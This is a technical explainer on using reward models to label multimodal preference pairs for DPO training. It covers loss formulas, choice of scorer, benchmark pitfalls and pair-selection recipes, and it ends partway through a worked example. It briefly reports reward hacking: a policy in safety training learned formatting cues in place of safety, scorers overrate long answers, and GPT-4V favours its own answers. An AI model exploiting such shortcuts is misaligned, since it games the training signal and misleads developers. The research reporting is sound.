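# Labelling multimodal preference data with reward-model scores

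## What preference labels are and how a reward model supplies them

Preference labels let developers train an AI model on comparisons between responses. A developer collects two responses to the same prompt, labels one as better, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training on these labels makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better ones. In multimodal data, the prompt or the response includes an image or a video. Human annotators can choose the better response, but many developers now use a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like a response and express that as a score. The developer then labels the response with the higher score as better.

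*Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) gives an example of a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better than the other. The prompt is an image of a ceramic vase and a question about how its flowing lines and blue-green glaze mimic the motion of ocean waves. One response says directly that the wavy lines give a sense of movement and the colours recall the sea. The other opens by calling the vase a beautiful piece of art, returns to the glaze several times, and ends by remarking that the vase would suit any room. The direct response is labelled the winning response and the rambling one the losing response (many papers write "chosen" and "rejected"). The label comes from a reward model, and Wijaya and colleagues attribute the loss to needless repetition. Both responses describe the vase in much the same terms, so the label depends mostly on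 the writing.

Other pairs differ in a single fact. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, take a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" and change the fence to blue. The edited caption is labelled as the worse one without anyone having to judge the pair. However, according to *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), pairs built this way can drift away from what the model in training actually generates. This is why there is interest in sampling real responses and scoring them.

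In the other common setting, annotators compare two images generated from a written prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these comparisons from users of a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set contained 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 people. A reward model can score responses in either setting. *MSRL* (2026) defines it as taking an input x and a response y and returning one number, whether y is a text about a picture or the picture itself.

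### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on human choices, and the meaning of those choices depends on what the annotators had to decide. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, told crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements the image does not support) and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied on that. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons of videos' visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. Their annotators also graded each video from 1 to 5, so the two formats could be compared directly. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate than those trained on the grades at every dataset size, partly because people could still tell apart two videos they had graded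 the same.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves for rating sports teams from their results. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

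*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the gap between two responses' reward scores as the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the labeller will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1. Adding 5 to both makes the scores 7 and 6, but the gap is still 1 and the probability that the first is preferred is still 73%. Any constant c drops out in the same way, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, and comparisons cannot reveal it, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same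 preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A score of .8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts, as Li and colleagues point out. A developer can use the scores to rank four candidate responses to one prompt, but a rule such as "discard everything under .8" may be strict on one prompt and lax on the next.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust it on the human comparisons so as to minimise the average of

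reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

If the model scores the human favourite 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the favourite 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is larger. For questions about images, x includes the image. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained, turns the prompt and the picture into two vectors and takes their inner product as the score. Such training has since grown in scale. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a 27-billion-parameter model to about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

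Kirstain and colleagues kept ties in the training data, with a target of one half for each image. Liu and colleagues found that a plain Bradley-Terry model often gave clearly different scores to two videos that annotators had called equal. A scorer that does this will produce confident labels where people saw no difference. A version with an explicit probability of a tie kept the score gaps for these pairs near zero.

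### What DPO does with a labelled pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text, is the training method that most often uses these pairs. It involves two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, is frozen from before alignment and limits how far the policy moves.

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning on a reward model: earn a high reward, minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this trade-off satisfies

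r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The last term is very hard to compute. But it is a per-prompt constant, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as c did above. What remains can stand in for the reward, and putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a winning response w and a losing response l:

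DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(w | x) / ref(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / ref(l | x) ) )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the winning response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the losing response. The loss falls as the difference between them grows. A larger β gives this difference more weight, so the policy can reach the same low loss with a smaller change in its probabilities.

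Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy and the reference model both start with a log-probability of −80 for the winning answer and −78 for the losing one. Both log-ratios are zero, so the DPO loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −76 and −82. The winning answer has gained 4 and the losing answer has dropped 4, a difference of 8. Multiplied by β, that is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the loss falls to 0.37. The pair's gradient weight also falls, from 0.5β to 0.31β. If the pair had been mislabelled with the answers reversed, the same policy would have a loss of 1.17 and a gradient weight of 0.69β. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the policy has learned so far, and its formula can't distinguish a correct label that is hard to learn from a mistaken one.

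The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes, so a winning answer that drops by 2 and a losing answer that drops by 10 give the same 0.8, and the loss can improve while the winning answer becomes less likely. The reward model's scores don't appear in the loss, so a pair that the scorer separated by 0.01 is treated the same as a pair it separated by 3. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that reducing a scored list to pairs discards the size of the gaps and all the candidates in between.

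Image generators need a different version of the loss. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and computing the probability of the finished image is impractical. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. Training adds a random amount of noise to the winning image, both the policy and the reference model predict that noise, and s(w) is the reference model's squared error minus the policy's. The same steps on the losing image give s(l), and the loss becomes −log sigmoid( β × ( s(w) − s(l) ) ). This trains the policy to improve on the reference model's denoising more for winners than for losers. Because these errors are on a different scale from log-probabilities, β changes too. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) sets it to 5000, compared with 0.1 in the example above. Many recent generators predict a velocity between image and noise instead of the noise, and Liu and colleagues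 derived the matching loss with velocity errors. Their derivation makes β vary with the noise level, but this led to visual artifacts in their experiments, and holding β constant worked better.

### Scoring once or scoring live

A reward model can be used during training or before it. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses throughout training, and the reward model's scores for them guide each update. Sun and colleagues used this method to align a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. "Labelling with reward-model scores" means that the reward model scores the candidate responses once, before training. A rule then uses the scores to pick winning and losing responses, and the resulting dataset stays fixed while DPO runs.

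The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Ovis team, describes a pipeline that uses reward models both to label preference pairs and to score images during training. For the DPO stage, the team took a high-quality image for each prompt, generated a second image with its own model, ran both through several scorers, and labelled the one with the higher combined score the winner. In a later stage of roughly 500 steps, reward models scored groups of newly generated images during training. This later stage used the size of each score relative to the group's average, which removes the per-prompt constant, while the DPO stage used only which image scored higher.

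The two uses also go wrong in different ways. When Ban and colleagues trained an image generator using only live scores from a reward model, the scores kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then got worse. A policy that receives new scores at every step can keep moving towards whatever the reward model overrates. A policy trained on a fixed dataset doesn't receive new scores, and a developer can inspect every pair before training starts.

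Preference pairs made for one model may suit the next one badly. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns next to nothing from winning answers that the reference model would almost never produce. The arithmetic above shows why. If an answer's log-probability rises from −400 to −380, the gain of 20 is enough to remove most of the loss, but the policy is still extremely unlikely to produce that answer. Of the methods for reducing hallucination that Yang and colleagues compared, the one that drew both answers from the policy itself did clearly best.

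### Why developers do it, and where errors get in

That need for new pairs is probably the best argument for automatic labels, though cost is the more familiar one. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, estimate that labelling a dataset of Pick-a-Pic's scale costs about $200 with reward models and nearly $50,000 with people. Human labels can be affordable, since Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, but they are slow. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, report that 58 annotators and experts took two months to produce *MM-RLHF* (2025), a set of 120,000 comparisons for vision-language models. Few teams could repeat that for each new model, but a reward model can start scoring a new model's responses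 as soon as they exist.

A reward model's judgement may be outdated even when the responses it scores are new, because it learned from older human choices about older outputs. Liu and colleagues warn that scorers trained on early generated video may miss fine detail and penalise glitches that current generators no longer produce.

Errors can enter at each stage, from the human annotators to the reward model, the labels and the policy. Annotators disagree with one another. Kirstain and colleagues asked people to predict which image another user had preferred, and these predictions scored 68.0% on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Random guessing scores 56.8% on that measure. The reward model also fits the annotators' choices imperfectly. PickScore scored 70.5% on the same test and sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that matched the prompt. The best reward model compared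 in *RubricRM* (2026) scored 72.00 on the text-to-image part of MMRB2, a newer and separate benchmark.

Labels can mislead even when the scorer ranks correctly. Yang and colleagues note that both answers may contain hallucinations if they come from the same policy, and the pair then labels a false answer as the winner. DPO then pushes the policy towards whatever separates the winning responses from the losing ones. In the vase pair, that difference is brevity and directness. The label would have been the same if the winning answer had got the colour of the glaze wrong and the scorer had not detected the error.

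## Choosing the model that scores the responses

The choice of scorer limits what the labels can capture. A scorer that never receives the image can't penalise a false statement about it, and one trained on short captions may misjudge a long chain of reasoning. Scorers differ in their inputs, their outputs, and who made the comparisons they were trained on.

### Scorers for answers about images

The cheapest option is a text-only reward model such as ArmoRM, which is built on the language model Llama 3 8B and trained on text datasets of ratings and comparisons. It scores a response on 19 attributes, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and a small network weights these scores according to the prompt to give one number. Because ArmoRM receives the question and the answer but no image, in the vase example it could score the second answer lower for rambling but couldn't check the colour of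 the glaze. Its labels can therefore reflect text-only shortcuts, where wording alone determines which response wins.

A vision-language model with a score output takes the image as input. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and trained on about 190,000 comparisons, some 70% of which include an image. Much of this data came from public datasets with AI-made labels, such as LLaVA-Critic-113k, which was labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human annotators supplied roughly 50,000 comparisons of reasoning in mathematics and science. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite winning answers that a preliminary reward model had scored low, or barely above the losing answer. Because GPT-4o both judged answers and wrote some of them, the scorer may have learned to favour GPT-4o's style as well as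 its accuracy.

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a similar scorer, IXC-2.5-Reward, that also handles video. For their new data, they took existing good answers as winners and had their base model generate alternatives. GPT-4o picked out the alternatives that were worse than the original. For mathematics and instruction following, a program checked each alternative against a known solution. They dropped pairs in which the winner was much longer than the loser, so that the scorer wouldn't learn to equate length with quality. The policy they trained on the scores did better on their tests without this filter, and they attribute the improvement to judge models overrating long answers.

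*MM-RLHF* describes a scoring model that first writes a critique of the response. A second output layer then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The *MM-RLHF* team trained the model on the 120,000 human comparisons mentioned earlier, for which annotators also explained their rankings. These explanations were accurate but short, and training on them directly helped little, so the team told GPT-4o to expand them without adding new claims. A developer can read the critique to see why a response lost. But a mistaken critique can produce a mistaken score, and *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality of the critique as the weak point of this design.

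Other scorers return several numbers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, define 21 dimensions, such as object counting, object location and privacy. Their scorer, VL-MDR, uses the prompt and image to select the three most relevant dimensions and give each a weight. It then scores the response on each of them:

reward = the sum of weight × sigmoid(dimension score) over the three selected dimensions

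Suppose the question is how many boats are in a harbour, and the weights are 0.5 for counting, 0.3 for location and 0.2 for scene. An answer that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 on these dimensions gets a total of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.79. If the count is wrong and the counting score drops to 0.2, the total falls to 0.44, and the developer can tell which dimension caused the fall.

Chen and colleagues started with 414,200 pairs from seven public datasets, some labelled by humans and some by AI, and kept the 321,000 on which three judge models all agreed with the original label. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes pairs that the human annotator got right and the judges got wrong, which are the most useful pairs for training a scorer. Scoring responses on 21 dimensions seems to work better than giving them a single score. With the same 200,000 training pairs, the 21-dimension version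 got 70.81% of pairs right on VL-RewardBench, a test described below, and the single-score version got 64.55%.

### Scorers for generated images

Several scorers are commonly used for text-to-image models. ImageReward learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, PickScore from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, and HPSv2 from about 798,000 choices. HPSv2.1 is a later release of HPSv2, and HPSv3, from 2025, used about 1.17 million comparisons. All of them learned from people's overall choices, which mix how attractive an image is with how well it matches the prompt. They can also learn to give higher scores to images of certain people and styles.

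PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that measures how well an image and a text match. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (word pieces) of text. Li and colleagues scored captions averaging 150 words with CLIP, then scored copies in which they had changed a fact or rearranged the text. In 43% of the pairs, the edit fell beyond the limit and the score didn't change. A scorer with this limit can't lower an image's score for failing to match the end of a long prompt. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model and can read longer prompts.

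### Alternatives to a reward model

Developers can also prompt a general model to do the judging. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 12 models to 82,400 instructions. They had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, grade each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and they preferred the answer with the higher average grade. This cost $0.004 per instruction, which they estimated was about 1/45 of the price of human annotation. On 200 randomly chosen comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

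GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models it graded, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70, while the runner-up averaged 3.95. Some of that gap may be self-preference, but the grades reflected more than which model wrote each answer. When Li and colleagues always labelled GPT-4V's answer the winner, DPO lowered the policy's score on a visual perception test from 1,439 to 1,210. When they used the actual grades, DPO raised the score to 1,540.

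LLaVA-Critic is an open model trained to judge responses using GPT-4o's verdicts, so a developer can run it without paying for each call. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge model of either kind can't reliably grade answers to a question it can't answer itself, and that many judges favour a response because of its position in the prompt. To address these weaknesses, they give the judge a reference answer, have it score the responses both together and one at a time, and keep only the pairs on which the two methods agree. Adding the one-at-a-time scores cut their dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, and the reward model they trained on the smaller set was more accurate on all three of their benchmarks.

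A judge model is the better choice when the criteria are new, because changing a prompt is easier than collecting comparisons and retraining. A reward model is better suited to scoring many candidates, because it gives a response the same score wherever it appears in a list and doesn't have to generate text. Chen and colleagues needed 0.216 GPU-hours to run Skywork-VL Reward on all of VL-RewardBench, 0.423 to run LLaVA-Critic, and 0.218 to run VL-MDR, even though VL-MDR has 21 dimensions.

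CLIP can also score responses without any preference training. CLIP-DPO (2024) ranks a vision-language model's own outputs by their CLIP similarity to the image, filters them with rules, and makes preference pairs from the rest. This takes little compute and uses the image, but a single wrong detail changes the score only slightly. In the caption test above, the edits lowered the median similarity only from 0.303 to 0.294. CLIP is therefore a reasonable choice for catching descriptions of the wrong scene, but it is poor at distinguishing between two careful answers.

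When a question has a known answer, checking responses against it is usually better than using any scorer. MMPR, a dataset for training multimodal reasoning, labels responses that reach the correct final answer as winners and the others as losers. For open questions, its pipeline cuts a response short, has the model finish it without the image, and labels the result the loser. Zhang and colleagues object that a final-answer check ignores the steps in between, so a response can win with faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They also trained reward models on equal amounts of MMPR data and their own judge-made data. Training on MMPR data got 65.9% of benchmark pairs right, and training on their own data got 78.7%. That comparison tests data for training a scorer, so it doesn't show that answer checks make poor labels for DPO.

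Human annotators remain the best option when responses differ in small visual details, although a question with a long answer took the *MM-RLHF* annotators more than eight minutes on average. Unlike a scorer, annotators can also supply a winner or loser when the existing responses don't include one. The *MM-RLHF* annotators wrote a correct response when all the responses to a question were bad, and put a deliberate error into one when all were good.

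### How benchmarks test a scorer

Three benchmarks dominate for testing scorers on answers about images. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and the scorer is correct if it gives the better response the higher score. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, of which 749 test hallucination, 317 reasoning and 181 general questions. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so hallucination makes up 60% of the result. Macro accuracy averages the accuracies for the three categories. The two measures can rank models differently. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Skywork-VL Reward has higher overall accuracy than IXC-2.5-Reward (73.1% to 65.8%) but lower macro accuracy (69.0% to 70.0%).

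Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 public pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, sampled from the *MM-RLHF* data, has only 170, so each pair changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. MM-RLHF-RewardBench also adds a stricter measure, Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the scorer ranks all of its pairs correctly. If a scorer had an independent 80% chance of ranking each of three pairs correctly, it would rank all three correctly only 51% of the time.

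The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chen and colleagues are the source for VL-MDR, and Zhang and colleagues for the rest.

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 71.7 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 69.0 | 85.3 | 69.6 |
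| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 41.3 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2 | 67.1 | 82.0 | 63.0 |

Zhang and colleagues trained their own scorer, DT2IT-MRM, on 929,000 pairs after removing any that overlapped with the benchmarks. They warn that BaseReward's published numbers are inconsistent. Its category scores on VL-RewardBench support this, since they imply about 86% overall, while the published overall score is 82.2%.

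A model's score on the same benchmark can vary considerably between papers. Chen and colleagues give Skywork-VL Reward 72.98% and IXC-2.5-Reward 66.16% on VL-RewardBench, close to the figures in the table. But on Multimodal RewardBench they give Skywork-VL Reward 65.7%, almost nine points below Zhang and colleagues' figure. Gaps of a few points between scorers are therefore hard to interpret unless the same team ran both.

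A model's benchmark score can also be too high because the model was trained on similar data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 *MM-RLHF* pairs, and it scored 94.7% on the benchmark built from that dataset but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a public training set. Models trained on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, against 60–64% for other models, but did no better on the remaining pairs. Skywork-VL Reward, IXC-2.5-Reward and VL-MDR were all trained partly on RLAIF-V, so their VL-RewardBench scores may be somewhat too high.

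Even a high category score can come from a shortcut, such as favouring responses of a certain length. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of scorer on a 2-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the smaller scorer, which tended to favour short responses, got 99.8%, while the larger one, which tended to favour long responses, got 18.7%.

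Choosing the best of several candidates is closer to what a labelling pipeline does. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built two benchmarks in which a scorer has to find the best of four responses. The video benchmark has 495 questions, with rankings from about 94,000 human judgements. On this benchmark, their own scorer picked the best response 50.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 50.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On the image benchmark, their scorer got 62.5% and GPT-5 got 87.1%. However, GPT-5 had written some of the image responses, so a preference for its own style could have raised its score if the annotators also ranked those responses highly.

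Their scorer takes all the candidates in a single pass and gives each a score r, and training minimises

loss = −log( e^r(best) / the sum of e^r over all candidates )

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section. When Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data to score each response separately, its accuracy on the video benchmark was 37.6%, compared with 47.1% for joint scoring. With joint scoring, however, a response's score can depend on the other candidates and their order, so scores from separate runs aren't comparable.

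The order of responses has already distorted one published result. R1-Reward, a model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, was published with a macro accuracy of 71.4% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues found that its evaluation had always put the better response first and had used unreliable code to read the verdicts. When they ran the released model again, it scored 46.6%.

### From benchmark accuracy to the label error rate

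A scorer with 73% accuracy on VL-RewardBench may mislabel fewer than 27% of the pairs in a developer's own data, because the benchmark was built from pairs that existing models found hard. Qwen2-VL-7B, used as a judge, gets only 28.3% of them right, while random guessing would get about 50%. If 30% of the developer's pairs are as hard as the benchmark's and the scorer gets 95% of the others right, the label error rate is 0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 12%.

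The developer's pairs can also be harder than benchmark pairs, which often compare responses from different models. Candidates from a single policy tend to share a style and may share mistakes. Some of the disagreement with human labels arises because annotators disagree with each other. If two annotators agree on 76% of pairs, as in *VLFeedback*, no scorer can match both of them on the other 24%.

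In the best-of-four results, a scorer that misses the best video response half the time mislabels fewer than half the pairs, because a label is correct whenever the winner is better than the loser. If the scorer picks the second-best response as the winner and the worst as the loser, for example, the label is still correct.

Accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the scorer gets wrong. Two scorers can each mislabel 12% of pairs, one roughly at random and the other whenever the better answer is shorter. The second scorer's error is systematic, and a model trained with DPO can learn it as if it were a preference.

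### Does a better benchmark score mean better choices?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a scorer with higher benchmark accuracy is also better at choosing among a policy's own outputs. They built each scorer by training a single layer on top of an intermediate layer of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. Each training pair is a caption and an altered copy of it, like the red and blue fences described earlier. The scorers do well on benchmarks, and the largest got 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, against 65.8% for GPT-4o.

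In the selection test, two policies, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, each generated 16 candidates for 2,500 prompts, and each scorer picked one candidate per prompt. On image captions, the scorers' picks were no better than the policy's default output, which comes from always taking the most likely next word. In one set of captions by the 8-billion-parameter policy, 37.4% of the default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The rate was 40.0% for captions picked by the larger of two scorers, and a perfect selector would have reduced it to 9.0%.

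The results on hard questions about images depended on which policy had generated the answers. The 8-billion-parameter policy was often confidently wrong, and its most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. The smaller scorer's picks were right 77.6% of the time and the larger scorer's 74.0%, although the larger scorer had the better benchmark score. An untrained model that picked the answer to which it assigned the highest probability got 76.0%, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 56.9%. The larger scorer did slightly better than the smaller one with the 2-billion-parameter policy. Li and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy doesn't predict the gain from selection in either direction.

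A second experiment suggests why. Li and colleagues trained two scorers on different parts of the same caption data, one on edits that CLIP could detect and the other on edits it couldn't. Their accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench was nearly identical, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, however, the first scorer did worse than the second on hallucination pairs (72.0% against 78.4%) and better on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%). The two scorers had learned to reward different things, but the difference didn't show in their overall scores.

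Li and colleagues then retrained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, using automatic checks to decide which output was correct. Choosing captions with this scorer reduced the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the default output, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the scorer it replaced. The result was similar for generated images. On 160 hard prompts with 12 images each, a scorer trained on checked outputs picked an image that matched the prompt 5.4 points more often than random choice, compared with 3.0 points for plain CLIP. A scorer trained only on captions did 6.5 points worse than random choice.

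The finding is limited because the same check labelled the captions and measured the improvement, and that check covers only certain common objects. All the scorers were also single layers on frozen models, and may behave differently from fully trained reward models. Li and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which judge models' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with how well they selected answers on another test. Zhang and colleagues also found that DT2IT-MRM, the strongest of three reward models on VL-RewardBench, was the best at choosing among four responses in all nine comparisons. But in one of the nine, choosing with Skywork-VL Reward lowered the policy's score from 57.8 to 54.9.

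Results for DPO itself are also mixed. Chen and colleagues labelled pairs with several scorers and trained the same policy on each set. The policy's score on WildVision, a chat benchmark, rose from 54.9 to 68.2 with Skywork-VL Reward's labels and to 67.1 with MM-RLHF-Reward's, even though MM-RLHF-Reward performs close to chance on VL-RewardBench. In Zhang and colleagues' DPO experiment, DT2IT-MRM's labels raised one score from 60.9 to 73.3, while labels from the two weaker scorers raised it only to 63.1 and 64.4. When Li and colleagues ran DPO on a policy's own captions, the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with a scorer's labels and to 41.2% with randomly chosen winners. Benchmarks can help rule out weak scorers but are a poor basis for choosing between good ones. Li and colleagues recommend testing how well a scorer picks the best of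 the policy's own samples.

### What to ask about a scorer

A scoring model that doesn't take the image as input can reward clear writing but can't distinguish a true description from a false one. For generated images, it also matters whether the model processes the whole prompt or cuts it off at 77 tokens.

A scorer may be unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained one scorer to prefer human captions over a model's captions for the same images. It learned to recognise which caption a human had written. It got only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both responses, and picked captions with more hallucinations than random choice did. A scorer could fail in a similar way if the preferred responses in its training data came mostly from a stronger model and it was then used on a policy whose answers all share one style. The subject and language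 of the training data also matter. Zang and colleagues note that their data are mostly English.

When the aim is to reduce hallucinations, a scorer from a different model family than the policy is probably the safer choice. Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and leave the part that processes images unchanged. If a developer uses either one to align Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the policy and the scorer may miss the same visual details, and hallucinations about those details could go unpenalised. Training with a scorer from the same base can still bring gains. Zang and colleagues trained a chat model this way, and its WildVision score rose from 37.5 to 74.6, though its score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, barely changed (79.4 before, 79.0 after).

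## Turning scores into winning and losing responses

After choosing a scorer, a developer still has to collect prompts, generate candidate responses, score them, pick pairs and filter out the doubtful ones. How they do each step affects how many of the scorer's mistakes reach the training data, and what kinds, so the same scorer can produce quite different labels.

### Collecting prompts and generating candidates

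Most teams take their prompts from existing datasets. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) built UnifiedReward, which scores answers about images and video as well as generated images and video. They used it to align several models, taking text-to-image prompts from Pick-a-Pic and questions about video from a public dataset. The video data contained no multiple-choice questions. After DPO, the policy's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 65.0% on MSRVTT, a benchmark of open questions about video, but only from 58.1% to 58.4% on the multiple-choice LongVideoBench. Gains may not carry over to kinds of prompt missing from the training data, so the prompts should resemble what users will ask.

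The candidates can come from the policy itself or from several models. Sampling from the policy yields winning responses that it can already produce, which DPO needs, and losing responses that contain its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that when developers make losing responses by inserting errors into correct answers, the policy is trained to avoid errors it might never have made. However, if all the candidates come from the policy, they may share a mistake. To address this, Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V correct the policy's answers with as few changes as possible, fine-tune the policy on the corrected answers so that they are no longer improbable, and then run DPO. With 4,800 examples, this cut the hallucination rate on one benchmark by a further 13.26% compared with the previous best method, which had used 16,000.

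Sampling from several models gives more varied candidates, some better than anything the policy would write. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) describes sampling N answers from each of M models, for N × M candidates per prompt. But the policy may learn to tell the sources apart. *More is Less* (2025) reports this kind of reward hacking in text-only safety training, where the winning responses came from an existing dataset and the losing ones from models. The generated responses contained stray speaker labels and list symbols, so a policy could separate winners from losers without learning anything about safety. Filtering out responses that differed in relevance barely changed how easy the trained models were to attack.

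A mixture can still help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) added pairs whose losing responses came from the policy, making up 10% of a text dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the dataset's winning responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

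### Two recipes for picking the pair

UnifiedReward can compare two responses or score one alone, and Wang and colleagues use it both ways. They generate 10 candidates per prompt and divide them into five pairs. UnifiedReward picks the better candidate in each pair, producing a list of five winners and a list of five losers. It then scores all 10 individually. The highest-scoring candidate on the winners' list becomes the winning response, and the lowest-scoring candidate on the losers' list becomes the losing response. This gave them 10,000 pairs for video generation and 14,000 for each of their other tasks.

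Chen and colleagues use a simpler method with their scorer, VL-MDR. They take questions and images from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset and sample six candidate responses per question from the policy, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much the candidates vary). VL-MDR scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring one becomes the winning response and the lowest-scoring one the losing response. This produces about 14,000 pairs. They train the policy on these pairs for three epochs with β = 0.1.

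Chen and colleagues describe this as strictly following UnifiedReward's pipeline, although it has fewer candidates and no pair ranking. Leaving out the ranking makes no difference for VL-MDR because it scores each response separately, so the top-scoring candidate would win any comparison and the lowest-scoring one would lose. The two-stage method gives a different result only when UnifiedReward's direct comparisons contradict its individual scores.

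Such contradictions seem to matter. Wang and colleagues aligned SDXL, a text-to-image model, on pairs built in four ways and measured the results with PickScore. Random selection of pairs gave 58.32, barely above the unaligned model's 57.82. Individual scores alone gave 60.89, comparisons alone gave 62.94, and using both gave 68.28. UnifiedReward writes its scores as text, so several candidates can easily get the same score, and comparisons may help to separate them. But PickScore is itself a reward model, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain people would notice.

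### An example with four candidates

Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a bus stop and the question of how many people are waiting there. The right answer is four. The policy produces these candidates:

- A (score 3.1): "Four people are waiting, two of them on the bench."
- B (score 2.8): "Four people are waiting."
- C (score 1.9): "Three people are waiting."
- D (score 0.4): a description of the shelter that gives no number.

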